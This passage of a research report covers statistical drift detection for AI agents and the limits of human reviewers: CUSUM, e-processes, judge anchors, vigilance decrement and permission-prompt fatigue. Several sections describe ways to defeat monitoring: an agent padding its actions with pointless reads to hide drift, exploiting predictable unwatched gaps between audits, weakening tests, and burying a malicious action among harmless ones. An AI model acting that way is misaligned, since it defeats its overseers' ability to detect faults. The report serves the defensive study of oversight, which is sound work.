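Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1, and a moving average smooths the result. Fernandez applied the score to a chain of delegated tool calls in n8n, a program for automating workflows. The first 50 calls set the baseline, and the next 200 followed a different pattern. The deviation rose from 0.095 to 0.403, passing the 0.30 alarm threshold nine calls after the change. No rule violations were detected in any of the 250 calls.

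This shows that such drift is possible, but it is little evidence of how common it is, because Fernandez designed the drift to stay within the rules. The n8n result comes from a single run. In a separate test, a stand-in for the language model chose tools according to preset probabilities, and Fernandez leaves tests with real language models to future work. None of the experiments includes a long run without drift, so they don't show how often the score would raise a false alarm. The score is also above zero for an agent that hasn't changed, because it includes the average risk of the tools. In 300-step simulations of gradual drift, the score took 80 to 208 steps to pass a lower threshold of 0.20.

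Freezing the baseline matters because drifted actions otherwise become part of it. This happened with another detector Fernandez tested, which compared the agent's last 30 actions with the agent's own updated history. The detector's score peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 within about 40 steps, even though the agent was still drifting.

An agent's pattern of actions can change without causing harm, so *DriftGuard* (2026) measures changes in actions separately from changes in security and task results. A problem can also develop while the pattern stays the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons, which a test of the approval rate alone would miss. A program can count tool uses or decisions, but a principal who cares about faults also needs somebody to judge a sample of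 actions and count the faults.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

Suppose reviewers find that 1% of an agent's actions are faulty, and the principal wants to know if the rate rises to 5%. One more fault doesn't show that the rate has risen, since an unchanged agent produces faults too. A monthly average would give a clear answer but take a month. Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that covers methods for detecting such a change as early as possible without raising too many false alarms.

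Its best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It starts from a baseline, here the 1% fault rate, and the change to look for, here a rise to 5%. Each reviewed action then gets a score:

score = ln(probability of this result after the change ÷ probability before it)

A faulty action scores ln(5% ÷ 1%), or +1.61. A clean one scores ln(95% ÷ 99%), or about −0.041. CUSUM adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

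*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + scoreₙ)

*W* starts at 0, and the alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold *b*. Keeping *W* from falling below 0 prevents a long good record from hiding a later change.

One fault raises the total as much as 39 clean actions lower it. While the fault rate is 1%, the total keeps falling back to zero. If the rate rises to 5%, the total increases by an average of 0.041 per reviewed action.

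In their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) contrast CUSUM with a chart that tests each observation separately, without using the evidence in earlier ones. They simulate a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of its standard deviation after observation 500, a change too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

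If nothing changes, a threshold of *b* gives an average of at least *e*^*b* observations before a false alarm, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains. To keep false alarms to about one in 10,000 reviewed actions, the principal can set *b* to ln(10,000), or 9.21. Six faults with at most ten clean actions between them would reach that threshold, and so would 11 faults in 216 reviews.

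When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly:

delay ≈ ln(average number of observations between false alarms) ÷ average score after the change

In the example, detecting the change takes 9.21 ÷ 0.041, or about 220 reviewed actions. If a random 2% of actions are reviewed, the agent takes about 11,000 actions before the change is detected. At the new rate, about 550 of them are faulty, compared with 110 at the old rate. An organisation whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would detect the change in a little over a day.

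Smaller changes take much longer to detect. In each row of the next table, the detector is tuned to that row's rise from 1% and uses the same threshold.

| New fault rate | Reviewed actions until the alarm | Total actions with a 2% audit | Days at 200 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,350 | 118,000 | 12 |
| 3% | 700 | 35,000 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 220 | 11,000 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 64 | 3,200 | 0.3 |

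Making false alarms rarer adds comparatively little delay. In the 5% case, reducing them from one in 10,000 reviewed actions to one in 100,000 delays detection by about 56 more reviews.

The rule for the threshold is also cautious. By a rough calculation, a threshold of 9.21 would give one false alarm in several hundred thousand reviewed actions in this example. A principal who simulated an unchanged agent could probably lower the threshold to about 5 and detect the change in about 110 reviews, while still having only one false alarm in roughly 10,000 reviews.

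A slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given false-alarm rate, provided the two fault rates are right and the observations are independent. Independence is a strong assumption for AI agents. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for treating a deployed model's work as a chain of dependent events, since each prompt and action can depend on what came before. One confused session could produce six faults in a row and set off the alarm even though the agent's general behaviour hadn't changed. Sampling at random across many sessions makes this less likely.

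### Reviewing more when the evidence grows

A 2% random audit reviews the same share of actions even when CUSUM's running total, which tracks evidence of a change, is climbing. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) introduces a version of CUSUM that skips observations when there is little sign of a change. If the total falls below zero, the method stops observing and raises the total by a small fixed amount for each skipped observation until it is back at zero, so it skips more observations after a larger drop.

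In the fault-rate example, a principal with a 2% budget would review one action and, if it was clean, skip about the next 82. If it was faulty, the principal would review every action until the total fell below zero again, which takes about 40 clean actions if there are no more faults. By a rough calculation, this method detects the rise to 5% after about 2,200 actions instead of 11,000, with the same average number of reviews before the change. In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, it also clearly outperformed skipping observations by coin toss. Using half of the observations delayed detection only slightly over using them all, and using a quarter delayed it by about six observations.

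People would find this schedule awkward because it may require nearly 200 reviews in a row, a whole day's budget in the example, whenever a real change occurs. Consecutive actions often come from the same session, so their faults are less likely to be independent. An agent that learned it had about 82 unwatched actions after each clean review could also exploit them, so the principal should vary the gap at random if that is a concern.

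The method also assumes the principal knows the fault rate after the change. Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee (2024), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control*, relax this assumption by designing the detector for the least favourable change within a known range.

### A bet against "nothing has changed"

Many dashboards instead use an ordinary statistical test to check whether this week's average differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain. At the usual 5% error level, one test of an unchanged agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating the test raises the chance of at least one false alarm, just as checking every step of a run does.

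An e-process avoids this problem by treating the evidence as winnings from a bet. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. In the fault-rate example, each faulty action could multiply the bettor's money by 5 and each clean one by about 0.96. If the fault rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 1

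So the bettor cannot expect to profit unless something has changed. As in E-valuator, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 5% if nothing has changed. The principal can therefore check the bettor's total after every action, and stop at any time, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

The CUSUM scores are the logarithms of these multipliers. The methods differ because a single bettor loses money while nothing is wrong. After 1,000 reviews at a 1% fault rate, the bettor in this example would typically need about 600 more reviews at a 5% rate to get back to $1. A detector can avoid this delay by starting a new bettor with $1 at every observation. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains that following the richest of these bettors gives a form of CUSUM, while adding up all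 their money gives another classic method. With these repeated starts, the guarantee concerns the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms. Li simulated streams of 1,200 scored items from two datasets, one of assistant responses and one of summaries, and ran an ordinary z-test at the 5% level after every new observation. The z-test gave false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in the first dataset and 67% in the second. An e-process given the same observations gave false alarms on 3% in both. When Li introduced a change, the z-test often seemed to detect it quickly, but in 16 of 60 streams from the first dataset it had raised an alarm before the change.

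### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

The measured fault rate depends on the grader. Many companies have a language model grade their AI system's work, and the model's provider may update it without notice. If the new version is stricter, scores fall and the system appears to have got worse. The company may then undo a good update to its own system. If the new version is more lenient, it may hide a real decline.

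Li's solution is a set of anchors, which are items that people scored before monitoring began. The judge scores a randomly chosen anchor after every few new items. The monitored system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed.

One e-process monitors the system's scores and another monitors the anchors. If only the first raises an alarm, Li's method attributes the drift to the system. If the second raises an alarm first, or within a set waiting period after the first, the method attributes the drift to the judge. It does the same when both the system and the judge have changed, because a company can't trust the system's scores until it has dealt with the judge.

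Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. In the first, a switch from one Gemini model to another raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five items, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams of responses and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. Detection was slow, typically taking around 500 items. A calibrated version of Page–Hinkley, an older method related to CUSUM, kept false alarms low but detected the switch in only 8% of response streams and 40% of summary streams.

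The second change was a stricter scoring prompt, which lowered scores and so could look like a decline in the system. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on responses and all 120 runs on summaries.

The anchors have to detect a change in the judge before the main monitor raises its alarm. In a test with an artificial change to the judge, Li used only 50 anchors and checked one for every 20 items. The main monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs on responses. A company that saves money on anchors may therefore get confident but wrong explanations.

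If the company changes its standard for good work, people also have to rescore the anchors, because the old scores reflect the previous standard. The same approach could check human reviewers for drift by mixing in old actions that several people had already agreed on, as long as the reviewers don't remember them.

### Changes nobody specified in advance

A CUSUM detector tuned to a rising fault rate will not detect that the agent has started writing longer emails. The principal could track dozens of measures, but each one adds false alarms, and the next change may affect something none of them covers. Zhou and colleagues deal with this by letting the bettor choose a new bet at every step.

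Before each new observation, the bettor studies the earlier ones and guesses what may have changed. For example, a language model might suggest that more restaurant reviews now mention ambience. The detector then checks whether the next review mentions it and compares the answer with the average in a calibration set, a fixed sample from before monitoring began. The bettor must choose the question before seeing the next review, so a clever choice can't produce an expected profit if nothing has changed. It must also choose without looking at the calibration set.

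Suppose 16 of the 30 reviews in the calibration set mention ambience. With a stake of one half, a new review multiplies the bettor's money by 1.23 if it mentions ambience and by 0.73 if it doesn't. If 52% of new reviews mention ambience, the money tends to shrink. If 88% do, $1 would grow to $1,000 after around 50 reviews.

The 52% and 88% figures come from an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues changed the mix of reviews. The detector that used a language model to suggest questions usually found the right one, and it was faster than detectors with fixed measures. One fixed detector started with a description of the correct topic but was still slow because the description matched the data poorly. Adaptive detectors also did better in similar tests with bird photographs.

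Zhou and colleagues also used records from an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Detectors that used a general numerical representation of the text were fastest this time, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions still helped explain the change. Their answers showed that clinicians needed to restructure drafts or delete unnecessary material less often after the update, and many of the rheumatologists said it had improved the notes.

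The false-alarm guarantee is exact only as the calibration set becomes very large, although 30 items were enough in the experiments. The theory also assumes independent observations. The experiments looked for changes in text and images, not misbehaviour by an agent. A language model may name something that merely accompanies the real cause of a change. A person still has to find out what happened and whether it matters.

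### What defeats these methods

A detector compares the agent with its baseline, so it cannot reveal that the baseline was already bad. If the agent had a 5% fault rate when the principal recorded the baseline, the detector treats 5% as normal. Short baselines make this easy to miss. That agent has about an 8% chance of showing no faults in 50 reviewed actions, and one with a 1% fault rate has a 61% chance. Even 1,000 reviews with 10 faults leave a 95% confidence interval for the fault rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The principal should therefore decide what fault rate is acceptable and also check whether the rate has changed.

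Borrowing a baseline or threshold from another model is also risky. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested drift detectors developed on GPT-4o-mini on two other models without adjusting them. A CUSUM detector caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 conversations that weren't drifting. The CUSUM detector needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, and the first change came at turn 34. Many sessions will end before a detector has enough data, so these methods are better at finding a change that affects many sessions than one that develops within a single session.

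A legitimate change of task can also set off an alarm. If a company gives its agents harder work, the fault rate may rise even though the agents have not changed. Xie lists other possible sources of change, including users, retrieved documents and tools, and suggests responses such as human review, recalibration or suspending one feature. Once the principal understands and accepts the change, it can record a new baseline, but doing so after every alarm would gradually make drift normal.

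Keeping a separate baseline for each kind of work helps detect drift that affects only one of them. Suppose agents do five kinds of task in equal amounts, and the fault rate rises from 1% to 5% in one kind. The overall rate rises only to 1.8%, which would take about 18 days to detect with 200 reviews a day. Five separate detectors with 40 reviews a day each would take under six days, with the same total number of false alarms. Li also found that a detector that pooled all topics never caught a mild decline in one of them, while separate detectors did. Splitting the work too finely would leave too few reviews for each detector.

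The principal can also give the agent the same reference tasks every week to distinguish a change in the agent from a change in its work. These tasks are the agent's equivalent of Li's anchors. However, an agent may recognise a repeated test and behave differently in it.

Very slow drift can do a lot of damage before it sets off an alarm. The total kept by the detector tuned to a 5% fault rate rises on average only once the true rate passes 2.5%. If the rate starts at 1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points a week, that takes 15 weeks, during which agents taking 10,000 actions a day would produce nearly 8,000 extra faulty actions. A chance cluster of faults might set off the alarm earlier. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of badly tuned CUSUM detectors assume that the total rises after a change, so they don't cover the period when the rate has grown but is still below 2.5%.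 The total of a second detector tuned to a 2% rate would start to rise after about four and a half weeks. A principal who compared each week only with the one before would probably never notice an increase this small.

Drift is harder to detect in an agent that adapts to the measure. Fernandez acknowledges that an agent could drift while keeping its deviation score low. For example, an agent whose writes had risen from 20 to 70 in every 100 actions could bring writes back to 20% of its actions by adding 250 pointless reads to each 100. Training that rewards a low score could produce this habit without any intent to deceive. The extra reads would also lower the fault rate per action, so the principal should count faults per completed task as well.

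## What happens to the human reviewer

Most of the calculations so far assume that a reviewer who opens a bad action recognises it. Real reviewers miss some, and how many they miss depends partly on how the principal arranges their work. Reviewer fatigue can even hide drift. Suppose an agent's fault rate doubles from 1% to 2%, while its reviewers go from catching 80% of the faults they see to 40%. They would report a fault rate of 0.8% before and after, and a CUSUM detector would find no change.

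### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for German submarines from the air missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and had good reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. People watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in about 1% of the movements.

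After the first half hour, participants missed many more of the skips, and they did not improve during the rest of the session. They recovered fully after a 30-minute break. Participants who also had to wait for a telephone message did worse overall, but they improved sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Warning people to expect more signals at a particular time had no effect.

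Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and its reported size varies. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about military crews, reports that detection in Mackworth's tests fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces results from three laboratories. In one, people detected about 85% of targets at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, the rate fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, so people in all three missed many targets even when they were fresh.

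A tired watcher may fail to notice a signal, or may notice it but decide it isn't worth reporting. Since the 1960s, researchers have argued about which matters more. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes recent studies in which the decline in performance came mostly from growing reluctance to report and from complete lapses of attention, and less from a weaker ability to tell targets apart. This is mildly encouraging, because reluctance may depend on how the principal treats reviewers who raise doubtful cases.

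Watching an agent live resembles Mackworth's test in some ways. Events come quickly, few matter, and the watcher has little to do in between. *Vigilance and Target Detection* also reports that people detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A faster agent would then be harder to watch even if it made no more mistakes per action.

But an agent's work is much more varied than a moving pointer. In some experiments, people who monitored 6 to 36 sources at once hardly got worse over several hours, but they missed many signals throughout. A principal who checks only whether reviewers get worse during a shift could overlook that they were performing poorly from the start.

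### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

A logged action stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, unlike the signals in Mackworth's vigilance test, which disappeared at once. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance tests and medical screening, where experts can look at an image for as long as they like. People still miss rare targets even when they have unlimited time to look.

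People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there, look at fewer objects before deciding, and become less willing to say they have found something. These habits save time and nearly always lead to the right answer, which probably makes them hard to break.

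This gives alarms an advantage over random audits that the earlier comparison left out. In the example with 10,000 actions a day, one in 1,000 randomly chosen actions is bad, compared with one in 26 flagged actions, so a reviewer is likely to be more accurate on the flagged ones. If auditors missed 30% of the faults they opened because faults were so rare, a 2% audit would be only as effective as a 1.4% audit that missed none, and its chance of catching a fault within 100 instances would fall from 87% to 76%. The 30% figure comes from people searching images, so the rate for reading logs could be quite different.

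### Relying on agents that usually work

Better agents make this problem worse. At a fault rate of 0.01%, a reviewer who checks 200 random actions a day sees only one fault every 50 days, and by then may have forgotten what a fault looks like.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the work or know what is going on, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is also happening to people who oversee AI agents. Their evidence for a lasting loss of skill is still fairly thin. It includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

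Over-reliance can also begin long before anyone loses a skill. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency is the tendency to stop checking a system that seems to work. Parasuraman observed in 1986 that even when instruments detect the targets, people face the usual difficulty of staying vigilant whenever the instruments malfunction.

Software developers show signs of both tendencies. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume code is correct if it passes its tests. That assumption would be unreliable if an agent had weakened the tests.

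Careless approvals can also affect the agent. Developers often train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success, a model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. The reviewer's mistakes would then make the next version harder to review. The risk is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how often this happens.

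### Answering too many prompts

People who approve every step have the opposite problem from Mackworth's watchers, because they have to respond constantly. Research that *From Delegation to Action Approval* summarises found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. This is partly because nobody can think carefully about hundreds of requests in a day, and partly because people stop trusting an alarm that is often wrong. If 96% of an alarm's flags are false, a reviewer who dismisses one without reading it is usually right, and each false alarm strengthens the habit of dismissing them.

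Many people turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that human review was part of the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

Permission prompts had also become much less effective in Claude Code. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Some of these users may have been working in a sandbox where little could go wrong.

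Most requests are harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

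The drop looks like fatigue or habit, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click. The low starting point is more worrying, because most testers approved a dangerous command before they had much time to get tired. Shorter sessions alone would not have solved that problem. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing manual approval with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

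Boredom and overload need different responses. A telephone call restored the attention of Mackworth's watchers, but another notification is unlikely to help a reviewer who has already answered 60 prompts.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, the independent researcher Emre Turan modelled what happens when more escalations make a reviewer less accurate. The model uses 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be difficult. Fifty-four are ambiguous, such as installing a package, and 23 are disguised or adversarial, such as an encoded delete command. Turan labelled 42 of the actions safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block.

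People may reasonably disagree about such labels. To estimate how much, Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who is strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The majority label matched Turan's own for 74% of the actions. Real reviewers might agree more often or less often than these simulated ones.

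An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest. The simulated reviewer then catches a dangerous action with probability:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *ℓ* is the number of escalations so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue sets in. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the chance of catching one falls to 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

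Turan tried different thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through, counting as dangerous any action that needs approval or should be blocked.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
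| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions get through if the guard escalates everything, and 42% get through at the best escalation rate. When the guard escalates fewer actions, it wrongly allows some dangerous ones, but the reviewer catches more of the dangerous ones it does escalate. Raising the capacity from 25 to 50 helps more than finding the best rate, reducing the share that gets through from 42% to 22%.

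Two-thirds of the actions in this set are dangerous, so a guard has to escalate many of them. In ordinary work, where perhaps one action in 1,000 is bad, the best escalation rate would probably be far lower than 64%, so nobody should copy that figure. The results also depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the 125 reviews, then by the formula a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would let about 52% of them through when every action is escalated. The reported 57% suggests that more of them came late, when the simulated reviewer was tired.

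Turan assumed the fatigue rather than measuring it. The finding that too much escalation makes oversight worse follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. Unlike Anthropic's testers, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh. It also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's participants did after a break. An experiment with people could find that reviewers decline more gradually, or that they are unreliable from the first prompt.

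Fatigue of this kind would also help an attacker, who could bury one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions, and its success rate reached the simulation's maximum of 80% by about 250.

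### What experienced users do

People change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience with it. In the Claude Code data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

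Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting, and they may have a better sense of when to do so. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It advises policymakers not to require approval of every action, because that would slow people down without necessarily improving safety.

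But the data do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Judging interruptions, like judging any alarm, requires a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate. If an agent went wrong in 1% of turns, users could interrupt 9% of turns and still miss every failure. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That could be sensible if those turns are going well.

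The reasons for interrupting are only partly reassuring, because many interruptions had little to do with catching a dangerous mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Anthropic's own model, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

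The increase from 5% to 9% may not reflect closer attention either. In the extreme case where users interrupt only in sessions with full automatic approval, and those sessions have as many turns as others, new users would interrupt 25% of turns in those sessions and experienced users about 22%. The overall rate would rise only because experienced users choose that mode more often. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

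A small study suggests that counting interventions can mislead because reviewers who miss defects can still look diligent in an activity log. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found defects varied greatly.

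Anthropic could test its interpretation by taking turns that people later found had gone wrong and checking how often the user interrupted before the damage was done. Comparing that rate with the rate for turns that went well would show whether experienced users have better instincts about when to interrupt.

### Asking less often and explaining more

The most obvious way to reduce reviewers' fatigue is to send them fewer false alarms, but this usually means missing more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports this tradeoff in an early version of its classifier. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked the blocked actions and reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so it is quite uncertain.

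With 10,000 harmless actions, this would reduce the false alarms from 850 to 40. People reviewing the shorter list would find more bad actions as long as it made them about an eighth more accurate, for example by raising the share of listed bad actions they caught from 60% to about 68%. That seems achievable given how much rarity and repetition affect people, but nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

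Like Cursor's agent, Claude Code further reduces interruptions by looking for a safer route when an action is blocked. It alerts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the alerts that reach a person are more likely to deserve attention.

The content of permission prompts probably matters as well as their number. For example, a prompt for the command `python cleanup.py` could list the files that the script will change. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of Claude's plans. They may reject more plans because a plan gives them something they can judge, or because they have preferences about how to do the work. The higher rejection rate isn't evidence that they catch more dangerous mistakes in plans.

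In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds for moving human judgement to this earlier stage, because checking each action defeats the purpose of delegation. They propose that the principal specify beforehand what the agent may do and when it must hand over to a person, then inspect the results and revise the rules. One of their examples is an agent that answers a research leader's email. Instead of approving every reply, its principal could require it to escalate anything that touches on confidential work. Such rules depend on the principal foreseeing what will matter, and the agent may not follow the plan its principal approved.

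### Planting cases with known answers

Planting known bad actions in a reviewer's work makes bad actions less rare. In the example with 104 flags a day, ten planted cases would raise the share of bad actions from about 4% to 12%. The reviewer could also receive feedback on each planted case, which ordinary work seldom provides. Mackworth found that feedback could reduce or prevent the vigilance decrement.

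*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets in visual searches. Making people respond more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but these also increased false alarms. A principal could try the same thing by starting each shift with a few minutes of practice on planted cases. In vigilance experiments, people who first trained with frequent signals later did better even when signals were rare.

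Planted cases may still be less useful than a second opinion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each case. A second reviewer would halve the number of actions a team could check, so a principal might reserve double review for the few actions that could do serious harm.

Even if planted cases don't make reviewers more accurate, they can still serve as the attention check described earlier. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted cases, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. At ten planted cases a day, getting through all 50 takes a working week. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed cases could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. The estimate can be too high if the planted cases are easier to recognise than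 real faults, or if reviewers learn to spot them.

### Breaks, rotation and giving reasons

Breaks have the clearest support, at least for watching. A 30-minute rest restored performance in Mackworth's test, and shorter ones may be enough. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of responses. Such breaks would take about a tenth of a reviewer's time. A rested reviewer would still have trouble with rare targets, which cause misses from the start of a session.

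Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. Working without AI some of the time could preserve the skills that Bainbridge feared operators would lose. If reviewers rotate in the middle of an agent's long job, though, the new reviewer has to learn what the agent was told and what it has done.

They also propose that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption an approval depends on. This should make it harder to approve out of habit, and it leaves a record for later audits. But they report early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, and slower responses did not help in Wolfe's experiments, which suggests that delay alone does little. If giving a reason adds 20 seconds to a 30-second review, the time that covered 200 reviews covers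 only 120. The extra time is easier to justify for an irreversible action than for a routine edit.

Most of these remedies come from research on other tasks, and few have been tested directly on people who review AI agents. A principal can test each remedy by comparing how many planted cases its reviewers catch with and without it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of declining attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes, and that reviewers may start working to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company tracks review times can wait before clicking "approve".

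## Dividing attention among many agents and many steps

Even a rested, careful reviewer has to decide which action to review next. The random audits described so far treat every action alike, but a principal often knows that its agents differ. One may drift quickly, another may handle more money, and a third may have gone unchecked for a month.

In the general problem, a principal has *N* agents and can inspect *K* of them in each period. An agent's condition may change between inspections, and the principal learns it only by inspecting that agent. Inspecting every agent equally often can waste a lot of attention, and so can always inspecting the agent that looks worst.

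### Three agents and one inspection a day

Suppose a principal has three agents and time to inspect one a day. Each night, every agent has a fixed chance of drifting. An agent that has drifted loses the principal a fixed amount each day until it is inspected. Inspection always finds and corrects the drift. The numbers are invented.

| Agent | Chance of drifting each night | Daily loss once drifted | Days since last inspection | Chance it has drifted | Expected loss today |
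|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $100 | 5 | 83% | $83 |
| B | 2% | $100 | 25 | 40% | $40 |
| C | 5% | $400 | 3 | 14% | $57 |

Agent A looks worst in its chance of having drifted and its expected loss today. But once corrected, A works properly for only about three days on average before it drifts again, compared with about 50 days for B. An inspection of B is less likely to find drift, but if it does, the benefit of correcting it lasts much longer.

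If the principal always inspects the agent with the largest expected loss that day, it inspects B only once every 25 days and loses an average of $48.29 a day. Inspecting the three agents in turn results in an average daily loss of $48.65, because a third of the inspections go to B, which seldom needs them. A rule that accounts for how long each correction lasts can reduce the loss to $39.86.

### A price for looking

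Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In the classic version, a gambler chooses which of several machines to play, and a machine's condition changes only when someone plays it. Gittins and Jones showed that the gambler can then score each machine without considering the others, and that always playing the machine with the highest score is optimal. In the restless version, machines keep changing while nobody plays them, and choosing by such scores is not always optimal.

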